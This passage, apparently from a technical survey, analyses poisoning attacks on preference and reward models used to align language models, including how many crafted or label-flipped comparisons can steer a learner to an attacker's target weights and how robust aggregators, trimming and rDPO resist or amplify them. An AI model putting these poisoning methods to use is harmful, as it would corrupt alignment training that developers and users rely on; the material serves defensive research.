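A developer can also change the training algorithm so that no single comparison has much effect on the weights. Hoang states that without this protection, one poisoned sample can make a linear or logistic regression learn any weights. This is true for squared loss, but for the logistic loss of a preference model it is true only for some target weights.

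### One sample against the whole dataset

In linear regression the label y is a number, and the loss ½(ω·x − y)² has the gradient (ω·x − y)x. The attacker needs a sample whose gradient at ω† is −g. Setting x = −g and y = ω†·x − 1 makes the bracket equal to 1, so the gradient is −g and the learner ends at ω†, however many honest samples it has. The defence needs limits on both x and y. Hoang writes that a limit on x would prevent the attack, but an attacker with a short x can still choose a y extreme enough to make the bracket as large as necessary.

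For logistic loss, Hoang's proof uses the sample x = g/σ(ω†·g) with label 0 to produce a gradient of g. The gradient of that sample is σ(ω†·x)x, which equals g only if ω†·g is zero. The correct condition is the gap bound for added comparisons with K = 1:

g·ω† ≤ ξ_max.

This condition is also sufficient if feature differences can have any length, because one comparison whose difference has the right length along g supplies the whole pull. In the kettle example, g·ω† is 0.92, so no single comparison reaches the target.

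No assumption about the features reconciles the two results. Hoang's statement would hold for logistic loss if the label could be any real number, because the gradient would then be (σ(ω†·x) − y)x and the attacker could again choose y so that the bracket equals 1. But a comparison has only two possible outcomes, and the labels in Hoang's logistic regression are also limited to two values. The statement would also hold if the attacker could submit gradients instead of data, as a participant in decentralised training can.

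For rankings, though, one unrestricted comparison is always enough. The attacker can aim at a scaled-down copy of ω†, and g·ω† approaches zero as the copy shrinks. If 1,000 honest comparisons of length 2 all point away from the target, one comparison can outweigh them if its feature difference is longer than 2,000. With B = 2, the same reversal takes 1,001 comparisons.

### Clipping and the geometric median

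Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights according to the average of the comparisons' gradients. Hoang studies two replacements for that average.

The clipped mean shortens every gradient longer than a limit Δ to length Δ, keeps its direction, and then averages. Each of the N comparisons therefore contributes at most Δ/N to the mean. This removes the advantage of a very long feature difference, but an attacker can still choose the gradient's direction. If B already limits the features, clipping at B changes nothing, and clipping below B also shortens gradients from honest comparisons.

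The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the gradients. If each gradient pulls on a point with a force of 1, regardless of distance, the median is where these forces balance. A gradient that lies at the median can supply any force up to 1 in any direction.

Suppose there is one feature and the honest gradients are −1, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.5 and their median is 1, so training continues. Adding three poisoned gradients of zero makes the median zero, and training stops. Three are enough because the honest gradients above zero outnumber those below it by only two.

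K poisoned gradients can hold the geometric median at zero if the honest gradients, each scaled to length 1, sum to a vector of length at most K. For the clipped mean, the clipped honest gradients must sum to a vector of length at most KΔ.

### Why extra features help an attacker who writes them

The attacker can aim every poisoned gradient in the same direction, while each honest gradient points along the features of its own comparison. If those features point in random directions in d dimensions, their cosine with any fixed direction has an average absolute value of about 0.8/√d. N honest gradients of length 1 therefore add up to at most about 0.8N/√d in a consistent direction, plus a random remainder of about √N.

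Hoang's main theorem turns this into a threshold. Let the honest features be equally likely to point in any direction. For any target, with probability at least 1 − 2/d, there are K poisoned points that make the target a stationary point, where the aggregated gradient is zero, provided that

d ≥ 169N²/K², d ≥ 1,024 and N ≥ 6,272·d·ln d.

For N = 10,000 and K = 1,000, the first condition gives 16,900 features. The theorem doesn't cover this example, because with that many features the last condition requires about 1.03 billion honest points, and even with 1,024 features it requires 44.5 million. The proof limits the length of the honest sum to 56√(2N ln d) + 12N/√d, which is about 25,600 in this example, although the sum of 10,000 vectors of length 1 can't be longer than 10,000.

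A direct estimate suggests that the attack needs far fewer poisoned points than the theorem implies. The sum over the honest points has a length of at most about √(N + 0.64N²/d), or 117 in the example, so about 118 poisoned points would hold the geometric median at zero. With 1,000 poisoned points, the attack would work with only about 65 features.

The theorem shows only that training would stay at the target once it got there. In linear regression, the attacker can give each poisoned sample the label ω†·x, so that its gradient is zero at the target and elsewhere moves the weights towards it. Hoang points out that the attacker can draw x from the honest distribution, which makes the poisoned features indistinguishable from honest ones.

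With logistic loss and the geometric median, a comparison's gradient points along −z for all weights, so scaling it to length 1 always gives the same vector. As a result, either every weight vector is stationary or none is. An attacker can stop training at its starting point by adding enough comparisons between options with identical features, because these comparisons always have zero gradient, but can't choose another endpoint. For the clipped mean, the proof relies on the faulty one-sample lemma, but it still works for logistic loss if Δ‖ω†‖ is at most ξ_max. A longer target vector can require more poisoned comparisons.

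A ridge penalty that adds λω to the clipped mean limits the attacker further. The clipped mean is never longer than Δ, so no weight vector ω longer than Δ/λ can be stationary. Hoang expects the penalty to offer little protection against short target vectors.

Hoang's experiments used two other robust averages, one that takes a median separately for each feature and one that discards extreme values separately for each feature. With 5,000 honest points, adding features first lowered the error of the poisoned models and then raised it, eventually above that of an untrained model. For linear regression, two poisoned points were enough to seriously damage the version that discards extreme values. Tests on images of digits and clothing, with at most 1% poison, showed the same pattern. The attacker in these experiments submitted gradients directly, which Hoang justifies with the one-sample lemma.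 Real poisoned data may therefore do less damage for logistic regression.

Undefended learners are also easier to shift when honest data spread over more dimensions. If N feature differences of length B cover d dimensions evenly, every singular value s is B√(N/d). The honest pull along any direction is then at most √N·s = NB/√d, which shrinks as d grows.

This is consistent with Kusaka and colleagues' finding that an attacker needs more label flips when there are more features. Their finding applies to a fixed reward and an attacker who can't write features, whereas Hoang's attacker writes the features and can aim at any target. Hoang estimates that flipping labels does √d times less harm than writing poisoned points, a factor of 130 at 16,900 features. The difference in learners doesn't explain the contrast, because both effects occur with an undefended learner.

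### Discarding the comparisons that a flip would affect most

Yang and colleagues limit the influence of comparisons before training begins. They use the fact that flipping a comparison's label shifts the DPO gradient by the same length whichever answer won. Their Trim-K method discards the K comparisons whose flips would shift the gradient furthest, without trying to identify which labels were actually flipped. A softer version gives those comparisons less weight instead.

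Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the lengths of the shifts. With at most K flips, the average gradient of the trimmed learner differs from that of ordinary DPO on honest data by at most

(s₁ + … + s_K + K·s_{K+1})/N + K·s_{K+1}/(N − K).

Without any defence, K flips can change the average gradient by at most (s₁ + … + s_K)/N, which is smaller, so this closed-form guarantee never shows that trimming helps. Trimming can still help if the discarded comparisons are much longer than the rest but have a similar average gradient, because discarding them introduces little bias. If all the feature differences have the same length, the attacker can flip comparisons that the learner keeps. Yang and colleagues found that trimming helped most when the flips were concentrated among the longest comparisons.

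### Guarantees for a corrupted share of the data

A developer may want a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker's target is. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker can inspect the data and change the labels, the features or both in a share ε of the comparisons. Their learner keeps the share 1 − ε of comparisons that its current weights fit best, refits the weights to them, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Because the attacker may have changed the features, the learner first estimates their covariance robustly and filters out outliers.

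The table shows how the bounds on the final policy's loss in expected reward depend on ε when the dataset is large and the other quantities are fixed.

| What the honest data must cover | Bound on lost reward | Share of corruption that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction | nearly proportional to ε | about ε/2 |
| The directions that matter for comparing the target policy with another policy | proportional to ε^(1/4) | ε/16 |
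| The target policy's average features, under a different coverage condition | proportional to √ε | ε/4 |

The first bound is also inversely proportional to a coverage constant, ξ. For single answers with features of length at most 1, ξ is no larger than the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of feature differences. These eigenvalues add up to at most 4, so the smallest is at most 4/d. The theorem requires ξ ≥ 5ε, so ε can't exceed 0.8/d. With 4,096 features, that limit is 0.02% of the data, or 31 of the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF. The theorem also requires on the order of d/ε² comparisons, which is about 100 billion at these values, before constants, so it offers no practical protection for a dataset the size of HH-RLHF.

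If the attacker only flips labels, the ordinary learner's error also has a bound proportional to ε. By the curvature argument used for certificates, εN flips move the weights by at most εB/(wξ), where w is the smallest slope of σ in the region that training visits and ξ is now the smallest eigenvalue itself. With ε = 1%, B = 2, w = 0.1 and ξ = 0.4, the shift is at most 0.5. The robust method mainly adds protection against altered features, whose effect on the ordinary learner has no such limit.

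Directions that few comparisons cover create a further problem when the learner collects comparisons one at a time. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that a standard unweighted learner facing total corruption C over T rounds can lose reward on the order of C√T, capped at order T. With C = 100 and T = 10,000, the learner could lose a constant share of the reward in every round. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) weights comparisons by the uncertainty of the reward estimate. C flipped labels add a term proportional to C to its bound on the loss, without the factor √T.

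### Random errors and chosen flips

Random label errors are easier to correct than flips an attacker chooses. Suppose option A wins 60% of its comparisons with option B. Flipping 10% of the labels at random leaves A with 58% on average, and a learner given the error rate can recover the original rate as (0.58 − 0.1)/0.8 = 60%. An attacker who chooses the 10% can flip only A's wins, which leaves A with 50%. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker corrupts the same share of it.

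Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build the correction for random errors into the loss. If ℓ(z) is the usual loss and r the known flip rate, their method, rDPO, minimises

[(1 − r)ℓ(z) − rℓ(−z)]/(1 − 2r).

This equals the loss on the true labels when averaged over the random flips. For log-linear policies whose data cover every direction, the error in the weights is on the order of √(d/N)/((1 − 2r)√λ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, so it shrinks to zero as N grows. The learner needs about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many comparisons as it would with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many at r = 10% and 25 times as many at r = 40%. When Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a test on generated film reviews, ordinary DPO ended with an average reward of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean data, while rDPO ended with 0.99 despite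 the flips.

The same correction makes chosen flips more effective. Under rDPO, a flip changes the total pull by z/(1 − 2r) instead of z, while the curvature stays the same. If an attacker flips a chosen 10% on top of the random 10% in the example, A's recorded share falls from 58% to 48%, and the corrected estimate falls from 60% to 47.5%. That is a drop of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 10 without the correction. At r = 40%, each chosen flip has five times the effect it would have without the correction.

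rDPO also makes added comparisons more effective, because it gives each one an extra pull of rz/(1 − 2r) that doesn't shrink when the comparison agrees with the weights. The limit ξ_max no longer applies, so one comparison of unrestricted length can plant any target, as Hoang stated for logistic regression. With B = 2 and a target of length 1, overcoming 1,000 directly opposing comparisons takes 4,119 added comparisons at r = 10%, compared with 6,327 for the ordinary loss.

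Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, find a related asymmetry when a developer randomly flips labels to protect annotators' privacy: corruption after the flips is harder to handle than corruption before them. Random flips weaken the effect of labels that an attacker has already corrupted, and correcting for the flips only restores that effect. If the attacker acts after the flips, the same correction amplifies the effect of the corrupted labels.

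Zhou and colleagues also improve on earlier bounds by reducing both RLHF and DPO to estimating the weights of a logistic regression. For DPO with corrupted labels, their statistical error shrinks as 1/√N. Without full coverage, the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues contains a term that shrinks only as 1/N^(1/4). Zhou and colleagues write that the results of Mandal and colleagues are either suboptimal or not rigorous because their proofs have gaps. The bounds in the table come from a version dated July 2026, after that criticism.

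Measurements on neural reward models also show a high tolerance for random errors. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were randomly swapped for one model and 33% for another. In a linear model with small gaps, randomly swapping a fraction r of the labels multiplies the gap by about 1 − 2r, so the gap would halve at 25%. Wu, Wang and colleagues needed only 0.3% of the labels to promote one chosen answer, although that is a much narrower goal than weakening the whole model.

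### Poison with correct labels

An attacker may not need wrong labels. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who adds only correctly labelled examples to make a learner misclassify a particular test case, so rechecking every label would reveal no mistakes. The analysis assumes that some rule available to the learner labels every example correctly. Bradley–Terry comparisons don't satisfy this assumption, because the weaker option sometimes wins.

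Suppose the attacker can add at most t examples, and the developer wants at most a share ε of test cases to be open to attack. Blum and colleagues prove that about dt/ε clean examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. For a linear preference rule, d equals the number of features, so with ten features, t = 100 and ε = 1%, dt/ε is 100,000. For some classes of rules, every learner needs at least a constant multiple of dt/ε clean examples.

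A voting argument shows why the number of training examples needed grows almost linearly with t. The learner can split its data into 10t blocks, train a classifier on each and take a majority vote. The t added examples can affect at most t votes, so the attack succeeds on a test case only if at least 4t classifiers would have been wrong on it anyway. Such cases are rare if each block is large enough to train an accurate classifier, so the learner needs enough data to fill 10t blocks of that size.

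If the attacker can add any number of correctly labelled examples, whether a learner can guarantee a small attackable share depends on the margin. Data have margin γ if no example lies closer than γ to the true boundary. With zero margin and at least two features, no learner can give this guarantee for linear rules, however much clean data it has. With a positive margin, Blum and colleagues give a method that needs on the order of d(2/γ)^d·log(2/γ) examples, where d is the number of features. For ten features, reducing the margin from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies this bound by about 20 million. They also prove that any learner needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with d.

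Some learning methods can be vulnerable to a single added example even when the margin is large. A support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, so one new example can move it. Blum and colleagues prove that a support vector machine can need a number of clean examples exponential in d to resist one correctly labelled added example, whereas the general bound for t = 1 grows only about linearly with d.
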